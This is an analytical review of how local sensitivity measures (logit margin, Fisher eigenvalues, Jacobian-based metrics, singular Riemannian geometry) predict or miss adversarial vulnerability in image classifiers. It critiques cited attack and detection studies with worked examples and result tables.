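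All the networks in this study were trained for robustness, so it is unclear whether the logit margin would also work in networks with standard training. Standard training doesn't directly penalise steep slopes, so the slopes may vary more between inputs. Long training may also cause neural collapse, in which the features of all images in a class converge toward a single point. Those images would then have almost the same logit margin even if their input margins were very different. Ngnawé and colleagues mention this as a possible way to lose margin consistency, but note that the collapse is never quite complete in practice.

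A test on standard networks would also need a much smaller budget than 8/255, because almost every input is fragile at that budget.

### A confident classifier that is steep nearby

A recent theorem shows that a large logit margin and a low loss don't guarantee that a classifier is stable near an input. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that for any chosen limits, a two-class classifier exists with a logit margin above the first limit, a loss below the second and a local Lipschitz constant above the third, all at the same input x₀. Their construction is

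f₁(x) = A − n u·(x − x₀),  f₂(x) = 0

where u is a vector of length 1. At x₀ the logit margin is A and the loss is log(1 + e^(−A)), which is tiny if A is large. A step of length t along u lowers the margin by nt, so the local Lipschitz constant is at least n. Since A and n are independent, both can be as large as we like.

This doesn't necessarily make x₀ fragile. The boundary is A/n away, which is 0.01 if A is 10 and n is 1,000, but 100 if A is 1,000 and n is 10. For any linear two-class classifier and any input it classifies correctly, multiplying the logits by a large enough number satisfies all three conditions without moving the boundary.

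A gradient would reveal the local instability here, although Asante and colleagues include gradients among the measures that can miss it. The classifier is linear, so its slope at x₀ is n, and dividing the margin by the slope gives the exact distance. For a gradient to miss the instability too, a classifier has to be flat at the input and steep a short distance away.

An existence proof of this kind rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often trained networks have such inputs or whether a ranking by logit margin is usually right. Measurements on trained networks are better evidence for these questions. The logit margin ranked inputs well in most of the networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, but it failed in DI0 and XU80.

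Asante and colleagues propose a different score for choosing which training images to attack during adversarial training. They alter a copy of an image, for example by flipping, shifting or partly erasing it, and divide the change in the logits by the distance between the two images. This ratio can't exceed the local Lipschitz constant of a ball that contains both images. But flipping an image usually changes it far more than an attacker would, so the ball may be much larger than the attacker's budget.

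CIFAR-10 networks trained with attacks on only the 20% of images in each batch with the highest scores reached 38.5% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 36.1% when every image was attacked. Choosing images by logit margin gave 31.9%, no better than the 32.0% from choosing at random. These results measure how useful the chosen images are for training. They don't show which score better predicts input margins, because the scores weren't compared with measured distances.

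### Shu and Zhu's influence measure

Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score that compares the change in the loss with the change in the class probabilities. For an input direction v, they divide the squared slope of the loss by the squared length of v in the Fisher metric, and take the largest value over all directions:

influence = max over v of (∇L·v)² / (vᵀFv)

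Here L is the loss and F is the input-space Fisher information. Rescaling the pixel values doesn't change the measure. Shu and Zhu present this as an advantage over Jacobian norms, which change with the input scale.

But the division also removes the slope. With two classes, let p be the probability of the labelled class and g the lead of its logit. Then ∇L = −(1 − p)∇g and vᵀFv = p(1 − p)(∇g·v)², so the gradient of g cancels:

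influence = (1 − p)²/(p(1 − p)) = (1 − p)/p = e^(−g)

The influence of a whole image therefore depends only on the network's confidence. If the label is the predicted class, influence ranks images exactly as the logit margin does. Like the Fisher eigenvalue, it misranks inputs A and B from the earlier example. The influence is 0.0000008 for A and 0.61 for B, although the boundary is closer to A. With more classes, the influence is at most (1 − p)/p, and it reaches this value if input changes can move the logit differences independently.

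Shu and Zhu tested whether influence could find unusual training images. They made ambiguous images by overlaying two digits from different classes, and influence detected these with higher precision than the length of the loss gradient did. This fits the formula, since a network is likely to be unsure about two overlapping digits. Finding ambiguous images is a different task from finding images near a decision boundary, although the two may overlap.

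They also mapped vulnerable areas by calculating the influence of single pixels and of squares 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide. In the two images they show, the vulnerable areas lie mostly in or around the object and expand as the squares get larger. Some expansion is inevitable, because a square's influence is a maximum over the changes it allows, and a larger square allows every change that a smaller one inside it does.

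A high value for a single pixel can also be misleading. For a greyscale image, the value is the squared derivative of the loss with respect to that pixel, divided by the pixel's entry in F. Doubling every derivative with respect to the pixel doesn't change the value, so a pixel with little effect on the output can score as high as one with a large effect.

Shu and Zhu tested the maps on two high-influence test images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. They slightly changed the highest-scoring pixel in each image, and the predictions changed significantly. The maps can therefore find a vulnerable pixel, but a test on two selected images doesn't show how often they do, or whether the highest-scoring pixel works better than the pixel with the steepest loss or a random pixel.

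### Flagging inputs on arrival

Scoring a clean input for vulnerability before an attack is a different task from detecting whether an incoming input is an attack. A clean image close to a decision boundary should be flagged in the first task, because an attacker could exploit it. Flagging it in the second would be a false alarm, because nobody has altered it.

A low logit margin can mean either that a clean input is vulnerable to attack or that an input has already been attacked. Ngnawé and colleagues found that adversarial examples from FAB had logit margins far below the detection thresholds, so the same score would flag them too. But FAB searches for the smallest successful change, so its examples end up near the decision boundary. An attacker who makes the largest allowed change can push the input further into the wrong class and give it a larger logit margin.

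Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that proposed the Fisher score, describe a detector for incoming inputs in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. The detector relies on the fact that an image altered by at most ε to change its class must be close to a boundary, because the original image is within ε of the altered one and the network gives it a different class.

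Suppose L is a valid Lipschitz constant for the logits in the ℓ₂ norm. If a perturbation within a budget of ε can change an image's predicted class, the image's logit margin is at most √2·Lε. Flagging every input at or below this threshold therefore catches every successful attack within the budget. In a test on SortNet, a network built to have a known L, the detector also flagged 10.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 95% at 1.0.

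For ordinary networks, where L is unknown, the detector estimates it by running its own ten-step attack on the arriving input. Let q be the logit margin on arrival and q′ the lead of the same class after this attack, which is negative if the prediction has changed. The estimate of √2·Lε is q − q′, and the detector flags the input if

q + q′ ≤ q − q′

This simplifies to q′ ≤ 0, which does not depend on the Lipschitz constant. The detector therefore flags an input exactly when the attack it runs reaches or crosses a decision boundary. A second version also searches for a nearby point with a larger logit margin, but it flagged about the same share of inputs in most of the tests.

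The table shows the first version's results on VGG16 with CIFAR-10, in per cent. The attacks on the standard and adversarially trained networks differed slightly, but both took many small gradient steps.

| ℓ₂ budget | Standard: attacks caught | Standard: clean images flagged | Adversarially trained: attacks caught | Adversarially trained: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 15.3 | 92.0 | 4.0 |
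| 0.1 | 100 | 29.5 | 94.9 | 7.0 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 74.8 | 97.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 92.7 | 98.4 | 29.8 |

The detector flags a clean image only if its own attack succeeds, so every false alarm in the table is a clean image that is fragile at that budget. It misses any fragile image on which its ten-step attack fails. On the standard network, the detector would be hard to use as an alarm for attacks. If one in 1,000 arriving images were an attack and the budget were 0.1, only about one in 300 flagged images would be an attack. The second version flagged 90.5% of clean images under an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the common threshold.

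An attacker who knows about the detector can try to make its internal attack fail. Zhang and colleagues tested this by searching for examples with the largest possible margin for the wrong class. At a budget of 0.1 on ImageNet, the first version of the detector caught 87.4% of these examples, compared with at least 97% of those from an ordinary attack. The second version caught 99.0%.

They also report that for 76.4% of successful attacks on the standard VGG16 at a budget of 0.1, the estimate of L was large enough for a formal guarantee of detection. Checking this condition requires the logit margin of the original image, so an operator who has only the altered image can't tell whether the guarantee applies.

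## Experiments that move the input and compare the result with the prediction

A local sensitivity measure predicts which input direction is most dangerous and how far a step of a given length will move the output. An experimenter can test both predictions by moving the input and running the network again.

### Stepping along the leading Fisher eigenvector

*The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* tests a one-step spectral attack, which moves an image along the leading eigenvector of the input-space Fisher information F. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the attack uses the sign that raises the loss. The paper compares this attack with a single step along the loss gradient on a small network for handwritten digits, a shortened VGG16 for CIFAR-10, and ResNet-152 for ImageNet. The table gives the share of images on which each attack fooled the network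 and the average ℓ₂ length of the shortest step that worked, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Gradient: fooled (%) | Gradient: step | Fisher: fooled (%) | Fisher: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.98 | 2.11 | 95.68 | 1.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.21 | 1.11 | 97.85 | 1.06 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.48 | 100 | 0.47 |

A long enough step along the leading eigenvector therefore changes the predicted class on nearly every image. The step needed is 15% shorter than with the gradient on digits, but only 2% shorter on ImageNet. With two classes there would be no advantage, because the loss gradient and the only Fisher eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue both lie along the gradient of the logit gap. The two methods can differ only when several rival classes matter, and on many images a single rival probably has most of the remaining probability.

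In the paper's theorem, the leading eigenvector is an "optimal" perturbation in the sense that the network doesn't compress the step when we measure input lengths with F and output lengths with the matching metric on probabilities. Every direction perpendicular to the null directions has this property, so the theorem doesn't single out the leading eigenvector or show that it is the shortest way to a boundary.

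The most sensitive direction also depends on the network. The team calculated steps of length 2 for one digit classifier and tried them on others. Steps calculated for ordinarily trained networks fooled adversarially trained ones on 23% of images on average, while steps calculated for adversarially trained networks fooled ordinary ones on 81%. The team had no firm explanation for this asymmetry.

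### Eigenvalues as a measure of distance and as an alarm

The same study plots the largest Fisher eigenvalue λ against the shortest successful step for 800 images of digits and CIFAR-10 objects. The step length falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of λ rises. The team takes this as evidence that the eigenvalue measures local vulnerability.

But this pattern could also appear if the eigenvalue measured nothing except confidence. In a two-class network with logit gap g and slope s, λ is p(1 − p)s², which is about s²e^(−g) for a confident prediction. Taking logarithms gives g ≈ 2 log s − log λ, and since the linear distance to the boundary is g/s,

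distance ≈ (2 log s − log λ) / s

If every image has the same slope, the distance falls in a straight line as log λ rises, as in the plot. In that case the logit margin alone would rank the images as well as λ does, without any derivatives. The study doesn't compare the two.

The team also used the eigenvalues to detect adversarial examples. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on each image's 20 largest eigenvalues to separate adversarial examples from clean and randomly noisy images. The AUROC was between 93% and 99% for five attacks on digits and between 80% and 99% on CIFAR-10. In nine of the ten tests, it was higher than for a combination of two earlier signals, based on how densely training examples surround the input and how uncertain the network is. A digit detector trained on one attack also recognised the others, with an AUROC of at least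 89%.

A ten-class network has at most nine non-zero Fisher eigenvalues, so at least 11 of the 20 must have been zero, apart from numerical error. The useful ones probably detect attacks because p(1 − p) is largest at a decision boundary, and many attacks stop soon after crossing one. The detector would therefore share the logit margin's weaknesses, raising false alarms on clean images near a boundary and missing attacks that go well beyond it. The study cites research that broke earlier detectors by changing the attack's objective, but doesn't report testing its own detector this way.

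### Why the greatest change may miss the nearest boundary

Moving an input along the leading eigenvector can be a poor way to change the predicted class, partly because a large change in the probabilities may leave the same class on top. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Swapping the last two gives a KL divergence of 0.42 but leaves the prediction unchanged. Moving to probabilities of 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10 changes the prediction, with a divergence of only 0.008.

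The other reason is that F describes the probabilities at the starting point, where the nearest rival may have almost no probability. Take a network with two inputs, starting at (0, 0), and these logits:

f_A = 0,  f_B = −1 + x₁,  f_C = −8 + 16x₂

The network assigns probability 0.73 to A, 0.27 to B and 0.0002 to C, so it predicts A. The boundary with B is 1 away along the first axis, and the boundary with C is only 0.5 away along the second. But the diagonal entries of F are 0.197 for the first axis and 0.063 for the second, so its leading eigenvector points almost exactly along the first axis, toward B. A step of length 0.6 along this eigenvector leaves the prediction at A, while a step of the same length along the second axis changes it to C.

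For a step of this length, the eigenvector doesn't even give the direction that changes the probabilities most. The KL divergence is 0.04 along the first axis and 1.53 along the second. The loss gradient has the same fault, because it also weights each rival class by its current probability. DeepFool would give the right direction, because its ratio of margin to slope is smaller for C (0.5) than for B (1).

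### Following the curvature with a second step

F changes from point to point, so the most sensitive direction can turn as the input moves. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations*, add a second step to follow this turn. Their ideal attack would follow a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line in a curved geometry, with F defining lengths. Since computing geodesics takes too long, they approximate the path with two straight segments:

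1. Calculate F at the image and move along its leading eigenvector, using 60% of the ℓ₂ budget. Go the way that lowers the probability of the predicted class.
2. Calculate F again at the new point and find its leading eigenvector.
3. Use the other 40% of the budget to move along this eigenvector, going the way that doesn't turn back on the first step.

The total change never exceeds the budget, but it can be much smaller. If the second step is at a right angle to the first, the input ends up at only 72% of the allowed distance from its starting point.

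The XOR function is a toy problem that shows why the turn in the most sensitive direction can matter. It has two inputs and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so diagonally opposite corners of the input square have the same label. Near the centre of the square, a straight step along the leading eigenvector often moves a point into the opposite corner's region, which leaves the label unchanged. In a network trained on this function, the two-step attack did better than the one-step attack at moderate budgets, especially near the centre, where the most sensitive direction turns fastest.

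Tron and colleagues then compared both attacks with AutoAttack on handwritten digits. The table gives the percentage of predictions that each attack changed in a small ReLU network.

| ℓ₂ budget | One step | Two steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| 1.0 | 30.9 | 34.9 | 38.6 |
| 1.5 | 61.4 | 66.6 | 71.6 |
| 2.0 | 82.0 | 86.2 | 90.9 |
| 3.0 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 99.7 |

At a budget of 1.5, AutoAttack changed 71.6% of predictions, while the single step along the leading eigenvector, the most sensitive direction, changed 61.4%. As a rough estimate, then, at least 10% of images had a class-changing step within the budget that the leading eigenvector missed. The second step closed about half of this gap.

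AutoAttack did better than the two-step attack at every budget from 1 to 4, although Tron and colleagues claim in their abstract that the two-step attack is more efficient at all budgets. They point out that AutoAttack takes many more steps, around 100 in some of its parts. The two-step attack had a small lead at a budget of 0.5, possibly because AutoAttack keeps pixel values within their valid range and the published two-step algorithm does not.

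It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from Fisher geometry. The theory expresses the second step through the curvature of the metric, but the algorithm only recalculates F, and any attack that recalculates its direction midway can adjust when that direction changes. The XOR network has two classes, so each spectral step lies along the gradient and the method is the same as a two-step gradient attack. A two-step gradient attack on the digit network, with the same 60/40 split, would show whether using F helps there.

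The second step helped most at medium budgets. Tron and colleagues say this is because a straight line is accurate enough for small changes, while even the corrected path is inaccurate for very large ones. But at a budget of 4, the single step already fooled the classifier on 99.6% of images, so the second step could hardly improve on it, however accurate the approximation was.

### How far the local prediction holds

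Instead of looking for a class change, Szymkowiak and colleagues measure how far the features move and compare this with the prediction from the pull-back metric. For a step of length η in a direction u of length 1, the metric predicts a squared feature movement of η²‖Ju‖². They average both the measured and the predicted movement over random directions and take the ratio:

r(η) = average of ‖h(x + ηu) − h(x)‖² / (η² × average of ‖Ju‖²)

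The ratio compares squared distances, so a ratio of 1 means that the features moved as far as predicted on average, and a ratio of 4 means that they moved twice as far. Multiplying all the features by a constant changes the Jacobian norm but not this ratio.

To see how the ratio behaves for small steps, we expand a smooth feature map to second order:

h(x + ηu) − h(x) = ηJu + ½η²H[u,u] + O(η³)

Here H[u,u] is the vector of second derivatives of the features along u. The squared length is

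η²‖Ju‖² + η³(Ju)·H[u,u] + O(η⁴)

Reversing u changes the sign of Ju but not of H[u,u], so the η³ term also changes sign and averages to zero. Dividing by the predicted movement, which is proportional to η², gives r(η) = 1 + O(η²). The team tests every random direction together with its opposite so that this term cancels exactly in the experiment too.

The experiments on networks trained on ImageNet used 17 step lengths from 0.01 to 100 and 2,048 directions per image. The reported ratio is the median over 64 images. For comparison, changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 is a step of length about 12. The networks included convolutional networks and transformers, some trained on synthetic images.

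In every trained network, the ratio stayed close to 1 for the smallest steps, rose to a peak and then fell. To see how this can happen, suppose a single feature has a slope of 1 up to a distance of 0.1 on either side of the input, a slope of 5 from there to 0.3, and is flat beyond that. The ratio is 1 up to a distance of 0.1. At 0.3 the feature has moved by 1.1 instead of the predicted 0.3, so the ratio peaks at (1.1/0.3)², or about 13.4. At a distance of 3 the predicted movement is 3 but the feature has still moved by only 1.1, so the ratio is (1.1/3)², or about 0.13.

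A Jacobian norm therefore underestimates the average feature movement for medium steps and may overestimate it for very large ones. The height of the curve varied between images, so the error could change how inputs are ranked, but the study doesn't report how often the order of two images changed with the step length. The position and height of the peak also varied between networks and datasets, so there is no single distance up to which a developer can trust the prediction. For example, blurring the test images mostly made the peak higher.

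### Adversarial training and random labels

Adversarial training reduced the local prediction about 2,000-fold and moved the peak outward, to steps 10 to 30 times as long. The prediction is a squared distance, so a very small step moves the features about 1/45 as far as before. Dividing all the features by 45 would reduce the prediction equally but wouldn't move the peak. The outward shift is therefore evidence that adversarial training changes how the network's response varies with step length, not just the scale of its features.

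A 2,000-fold drop in the prediction can overstate how much more stable the network is under a larger change, because the peak also grew taller as the training budget increased. If the ratio of measured to predicted squared movement at some step length rises from 1 to 20 while the prediction falls 2,000-fold, the measured squared movement falls only 100-fold. Comparing the two networks by their Jacobians would then overestimate the improvement at that distance by a factor of 20.

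Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested whether training alone produces the peak. Networks with random weights had no comparable peak. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the peak appeared early in training and largely persisted. The researchers also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them. This network reached 89.5% accuracy on the training images and 10.6% on the test images, about the same as guessing, and developed no peak. A network trained on images of random noise didn't develop one either.

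The team concludes that the peak is associated with learning a real relationship between images and labels. But both control networks were also trained without the random cropping and flipping used for the ordinary networks. Training a network on correct labels without cropping and flipping would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the cropping and flipping.

The ratio has a more basic limit as a test of adversarial vulnerability. It measures how far the features move, averaged over random directions, and features can move a long way without changing the prediction. A random step of length 12 in a 224 by 224 colour image also typically moves only about 0.03 along any one chosen direction, so a ratio close to 1 doesn't show that the prediction holds along the direction in which it is most vulnerable.

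### Large random changes and small chosen ones

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, measured how rarely random sampling finds a vulnerability that an attack has already found. For each image, they first used a gradient-based attack to find a small step that changes the predicted class. Then they drew 2,000 random changes from a ball with a radius 2, 5 or 10 times the length of that step, and recorded whether any changed the prediction.

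The table gives results for test images as percentages. For the first three datasets, the networks separated two classes at a time, and the figures are medians over several pairs of classes. The last three columns include only images on which the attack succeeded.

| Dataset | Attack succeeds | Random, 2 times | Random, 5 times | Random, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96 | 0.17 | 2.57 | 40.57 |
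| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.01 | 0.09 | 13.35 | 57.43 |
| German traffic signs | 77.00 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 36.07 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2 | not tested | not tested | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07 | not tested | not tested | 1.4 |

Testing 2,000 random changes up to twice as large as the attack's exposed the vulnerability in fewer than one in 500 vulnerable CIFAR-10 images. For the ResNet-50, even increasing the radius tenfold exposed it in only one in 40 vulnerable images. A developer who tested these networks with noise would conclude that they were stable.

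Sutton and colleagues explain this with a proof about a point near a flat boundary. A random change crosses the boundary only if its component perpendicular to the boundary is large enough, and the probability of this shrinks exponentially as the number of input values grows. For a CIFAR-10 image and a radius ten times the distance to the boundary, the required component is about 5.5 standard deviations, which a random change exceeds about once in 70 million draws. With 2,000 draws per image, the test would find about one in every 35,000 vulnerable images.

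The measured figure was 41%, so a flat boundary can't explain the results by itself. The boundary may curve toward the image, and the attack's step may be longer than the true input margin. At ten times the attack's size, the noise may also have hidden so much of the image that a two-class network gave the same answer for every image. The results support the claim that random tests miss most vulnerabilities, but the flat-boundary model greatly underestimates how often large random changes succeed.

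The argument also depends on a gap between the images and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues construct a case in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks toward zero as the number of input values grows. In that case, the chance that a random change crosses the boundary does not shrink to zero. A small but definite margin is enough for random tests to miss a vulnerability that an attacker can find by calculating a gradient.

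In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adding random noise to the training images, even in large amounts, also did not significantly reduce vulnerability to attacks, and accuracy fell a great deal. They argue that methods which certify robustness by adding noise are inefficient for the same reason. This is right if the noise is meant to find adversarial examples. But randomized smoothing, the best-known of these methods, certifies a different classifier, which takes a majority vote over the original classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input. Its guarantee doesn't depend on any of those copies being adversarial.

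Random probes can still estimate the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian if we measure how far the logits move instead of whether the class changes. Finding the worst direction requires either derivatives or a search that uses the results of earlier probes to choose the next ones.

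## Constructed cases in which non-injective maps mislead the measures

Local sensitivity measures are poorly suited to finding invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the true class changes but the prediction doesn't. They measure how much the features change, and in these examples the features may not change at all. Maps with one or two inputs can be worked out by hand, so they can be used to check exactly which conclusions the derivatives support.

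### Why the metric has no volume

A network with 3,072 input values and 512 features has at least 2,560 null directions at every input, whatever its weights. The rank of its Jacobian J (the number of independent directions in which the features can move) is at most 512, and the metric G = JᵀJ has the same rank. G is called degenerate because it has null directions.

A zero eigenvalue at every image rules out measures that use the determinant of G. For a map with as many features as inputs, √det G is the factor by which the map changes the volume of a small region. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so one zero eigenvalue makes it zero. A fragile network, a robust one and one with random weights would all score zero.

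Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations*, give a small example, a linear map from three inputs to two outputs:

J = [1 2 2; 3 1 5]

The Jacobian J has the null direction (8, 1, −5), so det G is zero. The smaller matrix JJᵀ has a determinant of 90, so a small patch perpendicular to the null direction grows in area by a factor of √90 ≈ 9.5. A researcher who wants a volume measure can use JJᵀ instead of G, but JJᵀ contains no information about the null directions. Its determinant is also zero if a single feature has a zero gradient, for example because a ReLU unit is off.

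A classifier has to discard information that doesn't affect the true class, such as the exact colour of the background. Degeneracy is therefore a problem only when the network discards information that the true class depends on.

### Curves of zero length

Benfenati and Marta develop a geometry that allows for null directions. They define the length of a curve γ(s) through the input space as

length = ∫ √( γ′(s)ᵀ G(γ(s)) γ′(s) ) ds

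This equals the length of the path that the output follows as the input moves along γ. A null curve is one whose direction is a null direction at every point, so its length is zero however far the input travels. In the linear example, every line parallel to (8, 1, −5) is a null curve.

The distance between two inputs is then the length of the shortest curve between them (strictly, the infimum of the lengths). Inputs at distance zero from each other form an equivalence class and all have the same output. A curve of length zero between inputs maps to an output path of length zero, which is a single point.

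Two inputs can have the same output without a null curve between them. The paper illustrates this with the Ackley function, whose surface has many separate dips. It plots four separate curves at the same height, which form four equivalence classes. The paper's conclusion contradicts this by placing all inputs with the same output in one class. The sequel, *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (Benfenati and Marta, 2021), also defines the class that way.

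The difference matters in practice, because the sequel introduces an algorithm that explores a class by following null curves. It can find only the piece that contains its starting point. Benfenati and Marta (2024), in *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, adapt it to larger networks:

1. Calculate G at the current input and find its null eigenvectors.
2. Choose a random combination of these eigenvectors.
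3. Move a short distance δ in that direction and return to step 1.

For a network that maps 784-pixel images of handwritten digits to ten outputs, the dimension of a class is given as 784 − 10 = 774. If the outputs are softmax probabilities, which add up to 1, only nine can vary independently, so the dimension is at least 775.

Each step is straight but the class may curve, so the walk can drift off it. For example, the classes of the function h(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² are circles. The null direction is the tangent to the circle, so by Pythagoras' theorem each step of length δ adds δ² to the output. If the walk starts on the circle of radius 1, 1,000 steps of length 0.01 raise the output from 1 to 1.1. Steps a tenth as long would reduce the drift over the same total distance from 0.1 to 0.01. Anyone who uses such a walk should therefore run the network at the end point to check that the output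 is unchanged.

### Rank assumptions and ReLU layers

If all the outputs can vary independently around every input, each equivalence class is a smooth surface whose dimension is the input dimension minus the output dimension. To ensure this, Benfenati and Marta (2022) assume that the activation functions are smooth and invertible and that every weight matrix has full rank. They note that weight matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost always have full rank.

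These conditions are not sufficient. Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output:

h(t) = s(t) + s(−t), where s(z) = log(1 + eᶻ)

The function s is softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Both weight matrices have full rank, but the slope of h is zero at t = 0, and h(t) always equals h(−t). The 2024 paper instead assumes directly that no layer loses rank. For functions with a single output, it also removes the points where the gradient is zero. The proof that the output is constant along a null curve doesn't depend on any of these rank assumptions.

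The 2024 paper extends the framework to convolutional, residual and recurrent networks and to piecewise differentiable activation functions such as ReLU. With ReLU, the dimension of the classes can vary, as it does for the function max(0, 3x₁) of three inputs. Where x₁ is positive, each class is a plane on which x₁ is constant, and G has two null directions. Where x₁ is zero or negative, the output is 0, so that half of the input space is one class, and G has three null directions in its interior.

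A null curve of this function can't cross from one of these regions to the other, because a curve that starts where x₁ is positive has to keep x₁ constant. Benfenati and Marta suggest in one example that it could cross, but they state in a later proposition that it can't. A numerical walk could still cross by accident, so their algorithm checks whether the number of null directions has changed.

Max pooling, a common layer that keeps only the largest value in each patch of an image, is continuous and piecewise linear, but their framework excludes it because they consider it discontinuous. If a null curve crosses the layer's corners only at isolated points, the output is constant between crossings and, by continuity, along the whole curve.

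### Features that leave out an input

The simplest misleading case has two inputs and one feature:

h(x₁, x₂) = x₁, G = diag(1, 0)

Suppose the network predicts class A when x₁ is above 0.5, but the true class is A when x₁ + x₂ is above 1. The prediction is correct at (0.6, 0.5). Lowering x₂ by 0.2 produces an invariance-based adversarial example, because the true class changes to B while the network's features and prediction stay the same.

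The zero in G is accurate here, because no change in x₂, however large, changes the feature. But G can't be used to tell whether the feature should depend on x₂. If the true class depended only on x₁, it would be correct for the feature not to depend on x₂, and G would be the same. The two cases differ only in their true labels, so no calculation on the network alone can distinguish them.

Ranking networks by low sensitivity can therefore favor those that discard too much information about the input. In the extreme case, a network that maps every input to the same features has a Jacobian of zero and no sensitivity-based adversarial examples, but it cannot distinguish between classes.

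### Two maps with the same metric

Now take two maps from one input to two features:

t ↦ (t, 0) and t ↦ (cos t, sin t)

The maps t ↦ (t, 0) and t ↦ (cos t, sin t) have derivatives (1, 0) and (−sin t, cos t). Both derivatives have length 1, so G = 1 at every input for both maps. The first map traces a straight line and never returns to the same point, while the second goes around a circle and returns every 2π. On the circle, the inputs 1 and 1 + 2π (about 7.28) have the same features, so they are a collision.

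Any quantity computed from the metric G alone is the same for both maps, including averages, maxima and the lengths of curves, so even knowing G exactly at every input wouldn't reveal which map has collisions. Benfenati and Marta's distance between 1 and 7.28 is 6.28 for both maps, so the two inputs are in different equivalence classes even on the circle, where their features are identical.

The Jacobians of the two maps do differ. Integrating J along the path from 1 to 7.28 gives the total displacement of the features, which is (6.28, 0) on the line and zero on the circle. JᵀJ keeps the speed of the features but discards their direction of motion.

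A steep map can also give nearby inputs the same features. For example, (cos 100t, sin 100t) repeats each time t increases by about 0.063, yet its metric is 10,000 everywhere, the same as for (100t, 0), which never repeats. High sensitivity is therefore no evidence that nearby inputs have different features.

A small ReLU network can produce the same problem:

max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t
max(0, t) + max(0, −t) = |t|

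Changing the sign of one weight in the second layer turns an injective map into one that gives t and −t the same output. The metric is 1 for both maps at every input except 0, where the ReLU units have a corner.

Collisions with no null curve between them require at least two ReLU layers. In a single ReLU layer, the inputs that give a unit a particular value form either a hyperplane or a half-space. The inputs that give every unit its particular value form the intersection of these sets, which is convex and so contains the line segment between any two colliding inputs. The output is constant along that segment, so the segment is a null curve.

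### A slope that is zero at one point

The map t ↦ t³ is injective, but its slope, 3t², is zero at t = 0. A zero slope at one point therefore doesn't prove that a map is invariant or has a collision. The map t ↦ t² also has zero slope at t = 0, but it has collisions because t and −t give the same output. Both maps have the same Jacobian and the same metric at t = 0.

A zero slope can also hide a sensitivity-based adversarial example. Suppose the class changes when t³ exceeds 0.001. At t = 0 the margin is 0.001 and the slope is zero, so dividing margin by slope gives an infinite distance to the boundary, when the actual distance is 0.1. This is a smooth version of the earlier example in which the margin was flat and then steep.

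Residual networks can contain a close approximation of this map. A residual block adds its input to the output of the layers inside it. If those layers compute −tanh(t), the block computes t − tanh(t), which is close to t³/3 near zero. This function is injective, but its slope is zero at t = 0. Benfenati and Marta state in the 2024 paper that residual networks meet all their assumptions, but this block doesn't meet the rank assumption because of that zero slope.

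### Features that the final layer doesn't use

The metric can also raise a false alarm. Take the feature map

h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 10x₂), G = diag(1, 100)

The leading eigenvector of G points along x₂, where a step moves the features ten times as far as the same step along x₁. But if the final layer uses only the first feature, with a logit gap of x₁ − 0.5, changing x₂ never changes the prediction, so there are no sensitivity-based adversarial examples along this eigenvector.

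The classifier may still make invariance errors if the true class depends on x₂. Two inputs can have very different features and the same predicted class, so an invariance error doesn't require a collision. If the features change a lot along a direction that changes the true class, they contain the relevant information, but the final layer may still discard it.

### Null directions, null curves and collisions

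The features are constant along a null curve, so the prediction can't change, however long the curve is. The curve therefore contains no sensitivity-based adversarial examples. But the true class may change along it, which would be an invariance error that can't be detected from derivatives along the curve, because they are all zero.

A null direction at a single point is much weaker evidence. At the point (1, 0), the function h(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂² has the null direction (0, 1), but a straight step of 0.5 in this direction raises the output from 1 to 1.25. If the predicted class changes at an output of 1.2 and the true class stays the same, this step produces a sensitivity-based adversarial example. The null curve through (1, 0) avoids the boundary because it follows the unit circle, where h stays at 1.

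When two inputs collide but no null curve connects them, the prediction must be the same at both inputs but can change between them. Suppose the circle network predicts A when cos t is positive. The inputs 1 and 7.28 both get class A, but inputs between about 1.57 and 4.71 get class B. The input 1 can therefore be part of an invariance error with 7.28 and also be only 0.57 from a decision boundary.

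### What "first-order certifiably robust" can mean

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) uses pull-back metrics to study paraphrases that change a text classifier's prediction. A budget η limits how far a paraphrase may move the text in the reference embedding, a second network that stands in for a judgement of meaning. Because words are discrete, the paper uses continuous coordinates to describe paraphrases near the original text.

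Let γ be the distance from the classifier's score to the decision boundary, η the budget, and S the largest first-order change in the score per unit of budget. In the linear model, a paraphrase can change the prediction only if ηS > γ. If S is zero and γ is positive, no budget is large enough, and the paper calls the input "first-order certifiably robust" in the direction the final layer uses.

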